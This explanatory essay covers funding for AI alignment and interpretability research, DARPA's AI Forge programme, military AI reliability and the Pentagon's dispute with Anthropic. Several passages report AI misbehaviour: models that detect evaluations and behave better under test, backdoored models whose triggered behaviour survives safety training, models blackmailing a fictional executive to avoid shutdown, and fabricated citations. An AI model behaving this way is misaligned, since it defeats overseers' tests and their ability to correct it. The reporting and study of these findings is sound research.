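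In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Google DeepMind's interpretability team concludes that the audit's tests had been measuring awareness of being tested, not alignment. The results don't support so strong a claim, because Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved less than the previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, even with its recognition of tests suppressed. Sonnet 4 misbehaved about 11 percent of the time on the first test and over 40 percent on research sabotage. Anthropic's interpretation, that recognition explained part of the improvement, fits the evidence better.

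The audit was useful to a company that wanted to know whether its tests made its product look better than it was, and to anyone worried about deception. But it didn't uncover a hidden objective. The altered model mostly complied with harmful instructions and did not pursue goals of its own. The researchers found no features for deception or secrecy among those that had changed, but acknowledged that this doesn't rule out deception.

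The underlying problem has since grown. Anthropic reports that the internal activity of Claude Sonnet 5, a 2026 model, largely distinguishes tests from real use, although the effect on its behaviour has so far been modest.

### Google DeepMind's doubts about sparse autoencoders

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked whether autoencoders could detect harmful intent in users' requests better than simpler tools, even when a request used a jailbreak, a prompt written to get around a model's safeguards. They trained detectors on about 4,000 examples and tested them on 3,850 from different sources, including jailbreaks that were not in the training data. They expected a detector built from a few readable features to ignore accidental patterns and so work better on new jailbreaks.

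Instead, ordinary linear probes did better, and were nearly perfect even on the new examples. A detector that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. A detector that used about 20 features could, but it did distinctly worse than the probes on the new examples. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. Probes also did worse on the autoencoder's copy of the activations than on the originals, which suggests that the copy was missing relevant information.

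As a result, the team gave autoencoder research a lower priority but kept the tool for exploring unexplained behaviour. In the same project, the team had used features to discover that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as whether they ended in brackets. A detector could have learned to look for brackets, which is the sort of fault a company wants to find. However, *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) reports similar results on such problems with simpler methods.

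*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports a harsher test, which compared fully trained autoencoders with versions that had important parts fixed at random values or kept close to them. If the usual measures of quality meant much, the partly random versions should have scored far worse. They scored 0.87 against 0.90 for how readable their features were, and 0.73 against 0.72 for how precisely researchers could use them to edit the model.

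Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial activations from 3,200 features they had chosen, so they knew which features the autoencoders should find. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real models, three of the four autoencoder designs found only 7 to 9 percent of them. These designs found the common features and missed the rare ones, yet their reconstructions still captured about 71 percent of the variation in the activations. This is a problem for the alignment researcher, because a hidden objective that affects one conversation in ten thousand could easily be among the rare features.

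Changing a model's behaviour doesn't prove that researchers have understood it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov et al., 2026) describes a case in which an edit changed a model's answer by activating an internal pathway the model had not been using. A company that only wants a different answer might not mind, but an officer who wants to know why the model chose the long road would get a false explanation from such an edit.

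Their survey of 138 studies, published in October 2026, suggests that the debate has settled on starting with a probe when a researcher knows what she is looking for. An autoencoder is more useful for discovering things she hadn't thought to look for, or for comparing models across many questions. Researchers still use autoencoders this way. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026), for example, uses autoencoder features to audit a panel of models.

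Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces a different tool for discovery, which translates an activation into a paragraph of English and then back into numbers. Training rewards paragraphs that let it recover the original numbers. According to *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, the paragraphs indicated that on 26 percent of problems in a well-known coding test, a Claude model believed it was being evaluated, compared with under 1 percent of real conversations. A paragraph is easier to read than a list of features, but it may not be more reliable. Korznikov and colleagues showed that the wrong features can still reproduce an activation accurately, and a misleading paragraph could do the same.

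### Does the research carry over to superhuman models?

A linear probe needs labelled examples. Companies have thousands of harmful requests, so they can cheaply train a probe to catch more of them, but nobody has examples of a superhuman model concealing its objective. Linear probes are therefore the interpretability tool that helps companies most and alignment researchers least. A company that only wants to block harmful requests has no need to pay for more ambitious interpretability research.

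The best evidence for carry-over comes from auditing games, in which one group of researchers trains a model to have a secret goal and another group tries to discover it. mpt.solutions' *claude was always thinking ahead now we can read it* describes a game in which a single hidden motive made a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 put chocolate in every recipe, ask for tips and break coding conventions. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* reports that AI agents equipped with these autoencoders beat other methods at investigating a deliberately misaligned model, and could succeed without seeing its training data. This is close to what alignment researchers need, since nobody told the agents what to look for.

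The DeepMind team adds that researchers can't experiment on models that don't exist yet, and it thinks that testing a method on today's most capable models is one of the best ways to predict whether it will work later. More capable models are also better to study, because earlier models rarely recognised tests or schemed. An auditor may not need to match a model's abilities to catch it. For example, she might be unable to check a thousand-page proof but still see that the model treats the session as a test.

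The first objection is that the games are artificial. People planted the hidden goals, so they knew there was something to find and what would count as finding it. A goal that arose on its own in training might leave different traces. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* gives the example of a lie detector that catches only models that openly reason about lying. It would score perfectly on an easy test but miss a model with a more careful strategy.

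A superhuman model might also use concepts that people don't have. Most feature labels in the Sonnet 4.5 audit already came from an automated system, and people could correct them by reading the passages. If the passages were about mathematics that nobody understood, the researchers would have to trust another AI system's description, and they would then have to supervise that system too.

Neel Nanda, one of the field's founders, now doubts that anyone will reach a deep and reliable understanding of what AI systems are thinking. He told Robert Wiblin in an interview that the most ambitious version of the research was probably dead. *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) argues for solving specific safety problems with whatever works, and points out that simple methods did better than complex ones in the Sonnet 4.5 audit.

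The research probably carries over well to finding problems but badly to ruling them out. A fault detector that misses a tenth of faults may still be worth buying, but it won't help much if it misses the one objective that would lead a superhuman model to seize control. CNAS describes models that Anthropic trained to misbehave when given a particular trigger. The models passed standard safety tests, and the hidden behaviour survived further safety training. Present-day buyers will pay for better detectors, which makes alignment research more productive, but they have less reason to pay for proof that nothing remains hidden.

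### Safety benchmarks that measure capability

A government that wants to fund alignment also has to distinguish it from work that only makes models more capable, which in 2024 was harder than many researchers had assumed. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) examined popular safety benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and found that about half largely tracked general capability. The paper uses the term "safetywashing" to mean presenting capability gains as progress on safety.

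They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning, then combined the results into one capability score, weighted to capture as much of the variation between models as possible (about 71 percent). They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and measured how closely the rankings agreed. In this table, a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
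|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages; used in research on supervising stronger models | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Human jailbreaks | Resisting prompts that people wrote to defeat safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
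| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

The capability tests had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another, so the first four benchmarks were at least as closely tied to capability as ordinary capability tests. A grant to raise those scores would achieve little, since companies would raise them anyway by building better models. Results on the last three got worse or failed to improve as models became more capable, so a government had more reason to fund work on them.

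The companies with the most capable models may also do the most safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if capability itself did nothing for safety. In the study, the correlation on TruthfulQA was still 0.70 among models that had not yet had chat training, which partly answers this objection.

A benchmark that tracks capability across models can still be useful for comparing safety methods on one model. Ren and colleagues accept this for the Brier score, which measures how well a model's stated confidence matches its results. It can show whether a technique improved one model, but across language models its correlation with accuracy was 0.96. They think researchers too often ignore such limits on what a benchmark can be used for. That is a good reason to design better benchmarks, but it doesn't justify their further conclusion that alignment theory is counterproductive,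 because a bad test of a supervision method can't show that the method is useless.

Later results have changed parts of this account. Anthropic reports much less sycophancy in Sonnet 5 than in its predecessor, so a company can reverse a bad trend by working on it. Rabanser and colleagues measured slow progress on reliability, which suggests that making agents more capable doesn't automatically make them dependable. The Sonnet 4.5 audit revealed that a model can score better on a safety test by recognising it, without becoming more capable or much safer, a problem the 2024 study didn't consider.

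The study didn't cover interpretability, which had no well-established benchmarks. Findings by Korznikov and colleagues suggest the measures in use by 2026 were still not good enough to guide a funder.

### Should the United States fund it for the sake of leadership?

The Federation of American Scientists' *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership* argues for interpretability research on the basis of its national benefits. It cites a national commission's 2021 warning that leaders won't adopt unpredictable AI, operators won't use it and Congress won't fund it. It also notes that in 2025 AI companies thought they might need five to ten years to reliably understand a model's internal workings, while some experts expected AI with human-level general abilities as early as 2027. If both forecasts were right, the government would have to choose between using powerful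 systems it didn't understand and falling behind.

The memo's three detailed examples are updating a model's outdated facts, making it forget secrets and blocking jailbreaks, all of which would soon help an operator or a company. Misalignment appears only briefly, among other possible weaknesses. Ren and colleagues warned that researchers might call capability work "safety" to please funders. The Federation does something like the reverse by promoting safety research as a route to leadership. A government persuaded on those grounds may fund only the parts that promise leadership.

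The Federation first asks the government to make interpretability a strategic priority and fund it through grants, prizes and tax credits. Tax credits for AI companies may add little research, since Anthropic and Google DeepMind already run research teams. Grants to universities look like better value. Korznikov and colleagues trained each of their autoencoders in about 12 hours on a single processor, using models that anyone can download, and their results cast doubt on measures the whole field relied on. Google DeepMind has published disappointing results of its own, but a company that sells its model as interpretable has little reason to pay for a test that might embarrass it.

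Universities, however, usually can't see inside the most capable models. The second recommendation would help by setting up research agreements in which companies and interpretability groups work with government bodies such as the National Science Foundation and DARPA, which has set its own interpretability challenges. The government would contribute knowledge of national security threats that companies lack, and outside researchers would be able to study models used in high-stakes work. CNAS notes that outsiders currently find it hard to judge whether a developer is doing enough on alignment. This is the most promising part of the proposal, provided that the agreements cover the search for hidden objectives as well as for weaknesses that an enemy could exploit.

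The third recommendation, that federal agencies should prefer interpretable systems when they buy AI, is premature. The Federation admits that this would require a ranking of interpretability efforts, which is difficult to define. If agencies used today's measures, a supplier could score almost as well with an autoencoder made partly of random numbers as with a properly trained one. Agencies could instead require suppliers of high-stakes systems to let independent auditors examine the systems' activations, which wouldn't require a ranking.

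The research also might not give the United States much of a lead, because Chinese companies could copy any published method. Any lead would have to come from using AI sooner in places such as intelligence agencies. If officials trusted a system because of a plausible but false explanation, they would be using something they didn't understand in the country's most sensitive work.

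## US military research on dependable AI

A faulty AI system can get soldiers killed, so armed forces have a more direct reason than most customers to want dependable ones. The Pentagon has funded research on dependable AI for years through its research agency, DARPA, whose newest programme, AI Forge, began in 2026. Its experience with unreliable automation goes back much further, and two of the worst cases involved the Patriot, a system of radar, computers and missiles that shoots down aircraft and other missiles.

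### The Patriot failures of 1991 and 2003

On 25 February 1991 an Iraqi Scud missile hit a barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery guarding the area never fired because its clock was wrong by a third of a second.

The battery's computer counted tenths of a second from the moment the crew switched it on, then multiplied the count by 0.1 to get the time in seconds. In binary, 0.1 never ends, just as a third never ends in decimals (0.333…). The computer had room for only 24 binary digits, so it cut off the rest and lost about 0.000000095 of a second with every count. The battery had been running for about 100 hours:

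100 hours × 36,000 tenths of a second per hour × 0.000000095 = 0.34 seconds

A Scud travels more than half a kilometre in that time. When the radar detected a possible missile, the computer predicted where a real one would be next and searched only there. Because its time was wrong, it searched the wrong place, found nothing and treated the first detection as a false alarm.

The error should mostly have cancelled out, because the prediction needed only the time between two radar readings, and both times should have been wrong by almost the same amount. But programmers had added a more accurate time conversion to some parts of the software and missed others, so the computer was subtracting a less accurate time from a more accurate one.

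The US Army had expected Patriot crews to move often and run the system for a few hours at a time, so nobody had tested it for 100 hours. Two weeks before the attack, Israeli users reported that the system became less accurate after eight hours. The Army warned crews against "very long" runs without saying how long that was, and released corrected software on 16 February. The software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. Until then, the crew could have corrected the clock by restarting the computer.

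In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three allied aircrew. In the Tornado's case, the software's description of a hostile missile was so broad that a friendly jet coming in to land could match it. The Patriot crews didn't stop the batteries from firing. A Pentagon advisory panel later found that the system worked largely automatically and that the army had trained crews to trust the software.

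### Why ordinary testing doesn't work on neural networks

CNAS thinks the testing and verification methods developed after such accidents work reasonably well for conventional software. Once engineers knew about the Patriot's clock error, they could find the instruction that caused it, calculate the error for any running time, and correct it without affecting how the missiles flew.

A neural network has no such instruction. Suppose a network that identifies aircraft sometimes mistakes a friendly jet for a missile on hazy evenings. Its answer depends on millions or billions of numbers, and none of them stands for haze. Engineers can retrain it on more hazy pictures, but that changes many of the numbers at once and might make the network less accurate at dawn.

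Testers also can't try every possible input to a neural network, since even a black-and-white picture of 20 by 20 dots has about 10^120 versions. They can't do this for an ordinary program either, but they can use its rules to work out which inputs it will treat alike. If it handles every altitude below 1,000 metres in the same way, a few tests cover all of them. With a neural network, success on two pictures doesn't guarantee success on a third that looks almost the same.

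Testers can still estimate how often a network fails. To be 95 percent confident that it fails less than once in 10,000 uses, they need about 30,000 tests in a row without a failure. But the estimate holds only if the tests resemble real use, and an enemy will try to create conditions that the tests didn't cover.

### What DARPA learned before 2026

DARPA began investing heavily in AI before chatbots became popular. DARPA's *Reimagining the future of artificial intelligence for national security* puts spending under its AI Next campaign, which started in 2018, at more than $2 billion. A later initiative, AI Forward, focuses on trustworthiness. Three earlier DARPA programmes dealt with the subjects that AI Forge now covers.

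The Explainable AI programme ran from 2017 to 2021 and tested explanations on people who were using AI systems to do a task. These users preferred systems that explained their decisions, but explanations improved their results only when the task was hard enough for help to matter. Complicated explanations could make users do worse because they took effort to understand. Explanations helped most when the AI was wrong, so short ones are useful to an officer who has to decide whether to overrule a system.

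Assured Autonomy, which began around the same time, tried to guarantee the safety of machines that contain a neural network. In one test case, a network used images from an aircraft's camera to estimate how far the plane had strayed from the centre of the runway. Researchers surrounded the network with simpler software that could slow or stop the plane if the estimates looked unreliable. They could also prove certain facts about small networks, but the calculations quickly became too large for bigger ones. The simpler software worked because everyone could agree on what a safe position on a runway was, but nobody can write such a clear limit for an agent that plans a military campaign.

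The third programme, Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception, began in 2019 and studied tricks such as a printed pattern that makes an image classifier misidentify an object. Its most lasting product was probably a set of public tools for testing defences against many attacks under the same conditions. The field needed them, as academic and industry researchers showed in 2020 when they broke 13 published defences by designing an attack for each one. The inventors had tried to test their defences against attackers who adapt, but not thoroughly enough.

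### How AI Forge began

AI Forge is the research programme that the Action Plan proposed in July 2025. The plan named the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's office for testing AI, as DARPA's partners. In January 2026 the organisers held a workshop with eight leading AI companies and the chief AI officers of more than 15 defence and intelligence agencies. The workshop led to DARPA's *AI Forge*, a list of 15 research challenges for American universities. DARPA published the list on 1 June and plans to revise it every six months, according to its launch announcement, *AI Forge* (2026).

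The interpretability challenges are meant to let operators predict what a model will do and find out why it went wrong. DARPA uses "AI control" to cover both making models follow instructions and containing those that don't. The robustness challenges concern deliberate attacks, including attacks by other AI systems.

Universities propose the projects, and a council led by DARPA and the NSF chooses among them. AI companies contribute computing power and credits for using their models, and the government contributes problems and data. Matthew Marge, who manages the programme, explains this arrangement in *Frontier AI for National Security* (2026). He thinks universities study a broad range of questions but lack computing power, while the companies have it but focus narrowly.

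The credits only partly solve the universities' problem, because they don't necessarily let researchers see a model's activations. Researchers might have to study a weaker model that anyone can download and hope that the results also hold for the stronger one.

### Would companies solve these problems anyway?

The case for public money rests on DARPA's claim that industry neglects these challenges because they "lack immediate commercial payoff". Marge writes in his slides that "the market will not solve this organically".

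Companies probably have commercial reasons to work on several of the challenges. One challenge is to build sandboxes, which restrict what an AI agent can see and do. Any bank that gives an agent access to customers' accounts would want one. Another is to track which parts of a product an AI wrote and what changed since the last version, which software companies also want to know. DARPA evidently expects the work to have commercial value eventually, since its *AI Forge* programme page predicts that it will speed up adoption by industry as well as by government. The companies at the workshop also had a reason to suggest problems that they wanted someone else to pay to solve.

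The claim is more convincing where a military customer needs something unusual. An intelligence agency may want proof that an agent can work with both secret and unclassified files without leaking information between them. An army needs systems that keep working while a hostile state spends months trying to corrupt them. It also needs a way to find the cause of an accident when it can't inspect the inside of the model it bought. Suppliers have little reason to develop such a method, since it might show that they were at fault.

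CNAS gives another reason to expect too little private research on alignment in particular. AI developers know that poor alignment could limit what they can sell. But hundreds of billions of dollars in company value depend on visible signs of having the best model, so managers find it hard to move scarce staff and computing power to a problem that may arise later.

### Unreliable or misaligned?

If AI Forge improved only reliability, it could be very useful to an army without making an AI catastrophe much less likely. CNAS wants the Pentagon to treat misalignment as a separate problem from unreliability. A merely imperfect logistics system wastes some fuel, but one that has learned to maximise the number of recorded deliveries might neglect troops under fire, who don't file paperwork, and keep supplying quiet bases that do. A misaligned system may also resist correction.

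CNAS suspects that misalignment will be more common in military use. War produces situations absent from training, and in those situations a model with the wrong goal stops behaving like one with the right goal. Companies also train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, but armed forces sometimes need them to keep secrets, deceive an enemy or help to use force. Training a model to do these things whenever it is authorized to, and only then, is harder than training it to be honest. CNAS's most speculative reason is that stories about military AI turning on its operators may influence models that learn from them.

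Much of the evidence comes from artificial tests. In a June 2025 Anthropic experiment, leading models often blackmailed a fictional executive to avoid being shut down. Critics called the scenario unrealistic, and CNAS accepts that misbehaviour outside the laboratory has been milder. But in conversations that resembled ordinary use, OpenAI's GPT-5 sometimes made up facts and citations that its own written reasoning contradicted.

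A model's written reasoning can help a buyer catch deception. The Pentagon could lose this check if it rejected every model whose reasoning mentioned cheating, because suppliers could train their models to stop mentioning it. CNAS prefers exercises in which a team of people plays a misaligned model, with the same access to email and code that the model would have, and tries to do harm without being caught. It also suggests buying from at least two developers, so that one hidden fault doesn't affect every system and one company's model can check another's.

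### Sorting the fifteen challenges

Misalignment appears often in AI Forge, which suggests that the military also pays for research it doesn't need yet. The table sorts the challenges by the problems DARPA describes under each. Some of these classifications are debatable.

| Area | Challenge | Mainly serves | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Finding the internal causes of a model's behaviour | Both | Operators could predict failures, and auditors could look for hidden goals |
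| Interpretability | Tracing slow-building failures without seeing inside the model | Present missions | Helps to establish responsibility after an accident |
| Interpretability | Automating explanations | Both | Includes checking that a fluent explanation is true |
| Interpretability | Explaining what agents plan and do | Both | Covers how an agent forms its goals |
| Interpretability | Evaluating AI systems that do science | Superhuman alignment | People may have to judge work beyond their own expertise |
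| Control | Making models follow intent and ask when unsure | Both | Covers badly specified and misgeneralised goals |
| Control | Recording the origin of every component | Both | AI systems may write the code or train other models |
| Control | Building secure sandboxes | Both | Assumes that the agent may be misaligned |
| Control | Correcting agents while they work | Present missions | Aims for quick corrections that don't interrupt a mission |
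| Control | Designing tests that predict real performance | Both | Covers deception, models that recognise tests, and rare catastrophes |
| Robustness | Withstanding corrupted training data | Both | A planted fault can be as well hidden as a wrong goal |
| Robustness | Resisting attackers who adapt | Present missions | Concerns hostile states and their AI systems |
| Robustness | Protecting teams of agents | Present missions | Keeps a team working after an enemy takes over one member |
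| Robustness | Securing systems that keep learning in use | Present missions | Lets a system adapt quickly during a conflict |
| Robustness | Measuring robustness | Present missions | Supports decisions about certification |

Six challenges mainly serve present missions, one is mostly about superhuman systems, and eight serve both purposes. This suggests that military funding does not simply go to reliability and leave misalignment to others. Research on reliability and misalignment overlaps because a wrongly learned goal is most likely to show when conditions change, and armies have to plan for changing conditions. Militaries therefore have a reason to fund research on misgeneralised goals even if they are not worried about an AI takeover.

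The challenge on recording where components came from may matter more for preventing catastrophe than it first appears. AI developers increasingly use models to write training code and produce data for later models. CNAS warns that a misaligned model doing this work could pass its faults on to its successors. A reliable record of what each model contributed would help investigators find the source of a fault and check that model's other contributions.

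DARPA's challenge closest to superhuman alignment is to find ways to evaluate scientific work by AI systems that know more than any human expert, including methods in which AI helps people judge AI. Its focus on science is an important limit, because scientific work is comparatively easy to check. A computer can check a formal proof, and a laboratory can repeat an experiment. A superhuman adviser's recommendation on national strategy might take twenty years to show results, and nobody could rerun history to check it.

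The list has already changed for the second round. GovSignals' *Accelerating AI breakthroughs for national security* describes an agenda with nine challenges and a new fourth area, AI assurance. The new agenda keeps the work on science beyond human expertise and adds a challenge on control over AI systems that carry out research and experiments by themselves. If anything, it puts more emphasis on very capable systems than the first.

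### Small budgets and short projects

In a letter reproduced in *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge*, Marge told universities to expect projects of $750,000 to $3 million or more, lasting up to a year. DARPA expected to make several awards. The first round then capped each project at $1.5 million, including overheads, according to *About AI Forge* by GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's online forum. A non-profit called Riverside Research handles the contracts.

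Even if DARPA funded one project on each of the 15 challenges at the full $1.5 million, the round would cost $22.5 million, or about 0.02 percent of American private investment in AI in 2024. That total doesn't include computing, and a good university team can do a lot with $1.5 million. But it is far smaller than the multibillion-dollar programme in the break-even calculations, and it can't do much to make up for underinvestment across the industry.

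In August 2026 the forum's website listed 129 participating institutions but no active projects or published results. The first round has since closed to applications. DARPA received nearly 130 responses to its first request for AI Forge, which shows that universities want the work, but it is not yet clear what the work can achieve.

The rules of the competition could bring back some of the skew that the list of challenges avoids. Each university may submit one proposal per round, on one challenge, and the winners must demonstrate their results to the council after 12 months. Suppose a university has one team with a better sandbox and another with an uncertain idea for detecting hidden goals. The sandbox will make a better demonstration, so the university has good reason to submit it. Separate places or longer grants for exploratory work would help.

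GovSignals also reports that research teams should release their results under permissive open-source licences, which let almost anyone use and change them, including people in China, even though project leaders must be US citizens or permanent residents. The programme is therefore a poor way to get ahead of rivals, but it still gives the United States systems that its own forces can depend on, which seems to be enough for DARPA.

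### Can more dependable systems cause more harm?

Drivers may go faster when their cars have better brakes, and the extra speed can offset some or all of the added safety. Economists call this risk compensation. An army could likewise give a system more tasks and less supervision once it fails less often. Robert Trager, a political scientist at Oxford, and his co-authors have built formal models of AI competition in which developers trade safety against performance, so better safety methods can lead them to take more risk.

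A simpler calculation with invented numbers shows how this could happen in a single army. Suppose each task the army gives to AI is worth 10. It hands over the safest tasks first, so its losses grow faster than the number of tasks. If it hands over *a* tasks, its net benefit is

10a − ra²/2

where r measures how prone the system is to fail. The army does best when a = 10/r. Suppose also that failures cost civilians and other countries twice what they cost the army, and that the army ignores this.

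| | Before the research (r = 1) | Research halves r | Research halves r, but a rule caps tasks at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks given to AI | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Value to the army | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| Losses to the army | 50 | 100 | 25 |
| Net benefit to the army | 50 | 100 | 75 |
| Losses to others | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Overall result | −50 | −100 | +25 |

The research makes each task safer but doubles the total losses, because the army uses the system twice as much. The army benefits, while everyone else bears the losses. This result depends on the extra tasks being as valuable as the earlier ones. If the army soon ran out of useful tasks to give the system, better reliability would reduce the losses.

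Some evidence suggests that the army in this example is realistic. CNAS expects growing pressure to relax limits on AI systems as they become more capable, since an agent that plans operations is more useful when connected directly to command systems. DARPA hopes its research will speed up adoption. In the challenge on systems that keep learning in use, it also takes the position that the military benefits outweigh the risks, even though the security problems are still unsolved.

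One answer is that an army in a hurry may not wait for the research, as the Pentagon's January 2026 strategy suggests. If the army hands 20 tasks to AI either way, halving r cuts its losses from 200 to 100 and other people's from 400 to 200.

This objection applies less to DARPA's challenge on tests that predict real performance than to work that simply makes failures rarer, because a good test can also lead an army to use AI less. Suppose the army believes that r is 0.5 when it is really 1. It will hand over 20 tasks and lose 200, which wipes out all the value it gets from them. A test that revealed the true figure would bring it back to 10 tasks and a net benefit of 50. Patriot crews in 2003 similarly trusted the software more than it deserved.

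A cap on tasks gives the best overall result in the table, but it leaves the army 25 worse off than having no cap. Commanders would have a reason to lift the cap in a war, when the pressure to hand over more tasks would be greatest.

### Whose standard of safety?

The Pentagon had safety standards before misaligned AI became a common concern. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the newer language of AI safety is weakening those standards. Both work at the AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and is often critical of the industry.

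In safety engineering, someone first decides how much risk is acceptable, and engineers must then show that a system stays below that level. Chauncey Starr, who helped found the field after working on the atomic bomb, proposed that nuclear power should cause at most 100 deaths a year per million people. He thought that in a democracy, experts should estimate the risk, and elected representatives and regulators should decide how much to accept.

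Khlaaf and Myers West think that AI companies and safety organisations have taken over both jobs. These groups have also borrowed terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" and use them more loosely. To an engineer, a safety case is a documented argument that a particular system is safe enough for a particular use. If a company applies the term to a broad argument about a chatbot's good behaviour, a general may think the chatbot has passed a test that was never carried out. The company can then cite a race with China or the danger of human extinction as a reason to accept more risk. Military standards influence civilian ones, so looser standards could spread to hospitals and power stations.

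They also reject the common argument that an AI system is safe enough if it makes fewer mistakes than a person. AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways. A tired soldier may misread a map, but he is unlikely to mistake a school bus for a tank because of a sticker on its roof.

For AI Forge, DARPA wants evidence that would give decision-makers "justified confidence" in AI, but it sets no maximum failure rate for any use. It also accepts that security will sometimes have to be traded against performance, but doesn't say who should decide how much. A research team under pressure to show results could choose a standard that its own system can meet.

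But the older standards aren't enough on their own. They can require a targeting system to fail less than once in 10,000 uses, and 30,000 tests without a failure would normally be good evidence that it meets that requirement. But if the model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, those results are weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Engineers who worked on the Patriot never had to consider whether its software could recognise a test. DARPA's challenges include this problem, along with estimating the chance of rare disasters instead of average performance.

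Khlaaf and Myers West could reply that an army should not field a system until somebody can show it meets the standard. That is a good argument against rushing AI into service, but it makes the research more necessary. DARPA could answer much of their objection by having officials who answer to Congress set the acceptable failure rate for each military use before the research teams begin testing.

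## Government as a customer, and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon could set an acceptable failure rate for an AI system and enforce it by refusing to buy anything worse. Suppliers that wanted the contract would then have to pay for the research needed to meet it, so the government wouldn't have to give them a grant. Buying power can also work against safety limits, because a government that rejects models over what their makers forbid gives every supplier a reason to forbid less. In 2026 the United States was using its buying power in both ways.

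### What agencies have to test

Three sections of the defence authorisation act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, relate to how the government buys and tests AI. Section 1533 requires the Pentagon to set up a team to write a common framework for assessing its AI models. The framework is due by June 2027, and the Pentagon has until January 2028 to assess its major AI systems. Section 1535 creates a committee to plan for systems more capable than today's, including artificial general intelligence, and to report to Congress in January 2027. Section 6603 gives the intelligence agencies purchasing and testing duties.

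Section 1535 comes closest to addressing superhuman alignment, but it produces a plan rather than a test that suppliers must pass. Section 1533 will probably affect suppliers' research more.

Civilian agencies mainly follow memos from the White House budget office. One, from April 2025, covers AI systems with serious effects on people, such as those used in decisions about benefits. Agencies must test these systems before use, monitor them, and make sure that people can step in. Under a companion memo on purchasing, agencies should avoid depending on one supplier, and suppliers may not train commercial models on non-public government data without consent. A third memo, from December 2025, requires the language models that agencies buy to be truthful and ideologically neutral. These rules reward work on faults that a benefits office might notice, so they too skew research towards reliability.

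In its AI strategy of 9 January 2026, the Pentagon judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment, and asked suppliers to make new models available to the military within 30 days of public release. The testing framework isn't due until more than a year after the strategy, so the Pentagon could buy several generations of models before the framework exists.

Whether the strategy's judgement is right depends on how the AI is used. If a tool that summarises reports arrives a month late, staff spend another month doing work it would have saved them. A faulty targeting system can kill the wrong people. The Pentagon also bears most of the harm from its own delays, but other countries would share the harm from a badly misaligned system. The Pentagon will therefore lean towards speed even if it correctly estimates the risks of both delay and misalignment.

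Under the heading "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism", the strategy also required officials to put "any lawful use" terms into every contract for AI services. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes how this requirement conflicted with Anthropic's terms.

### The two limits

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude since 2024. In July 2025 Anthropic won a two-year Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. The company's terms for the military allowed offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. They prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines use deadly force without a person deciding to.

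In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude couldn't yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably and that a mistake could have grave consequences. On surveillance, Anthropic argued that existing law was not written to address what AI makes possible, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. Amodei accepted that the Pentagon makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. But Anthropic also said that dropping the limits would "contradict our deeply held values", so a more reliable Claude might not have ended the dispute.

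Secretary of War Pete Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". His under secretary Emil Michael, who led the negotiations, gave two examples. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to a limit. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Media reports linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to that use, and nobody has shown that the company tried to stop it.

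The Pentagon's general argument is better than its examples. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that giving a supplier control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty about operations. An officer under attack can't wait for a company to decide whether its terms allow a response, and voters can't remove the company's managers for deciding badly.

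### From ultimatum to exclusion

On 24 February Hegseth told Amodei that Anthropic's concerns were understandable, but gave the company three days to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage military systems. Alternatively, he might use the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply Claude without the limits, which would treat Claude as indispensable rather than dangerous.

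Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase them out. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March. The following morning Michael emailed Amodei to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

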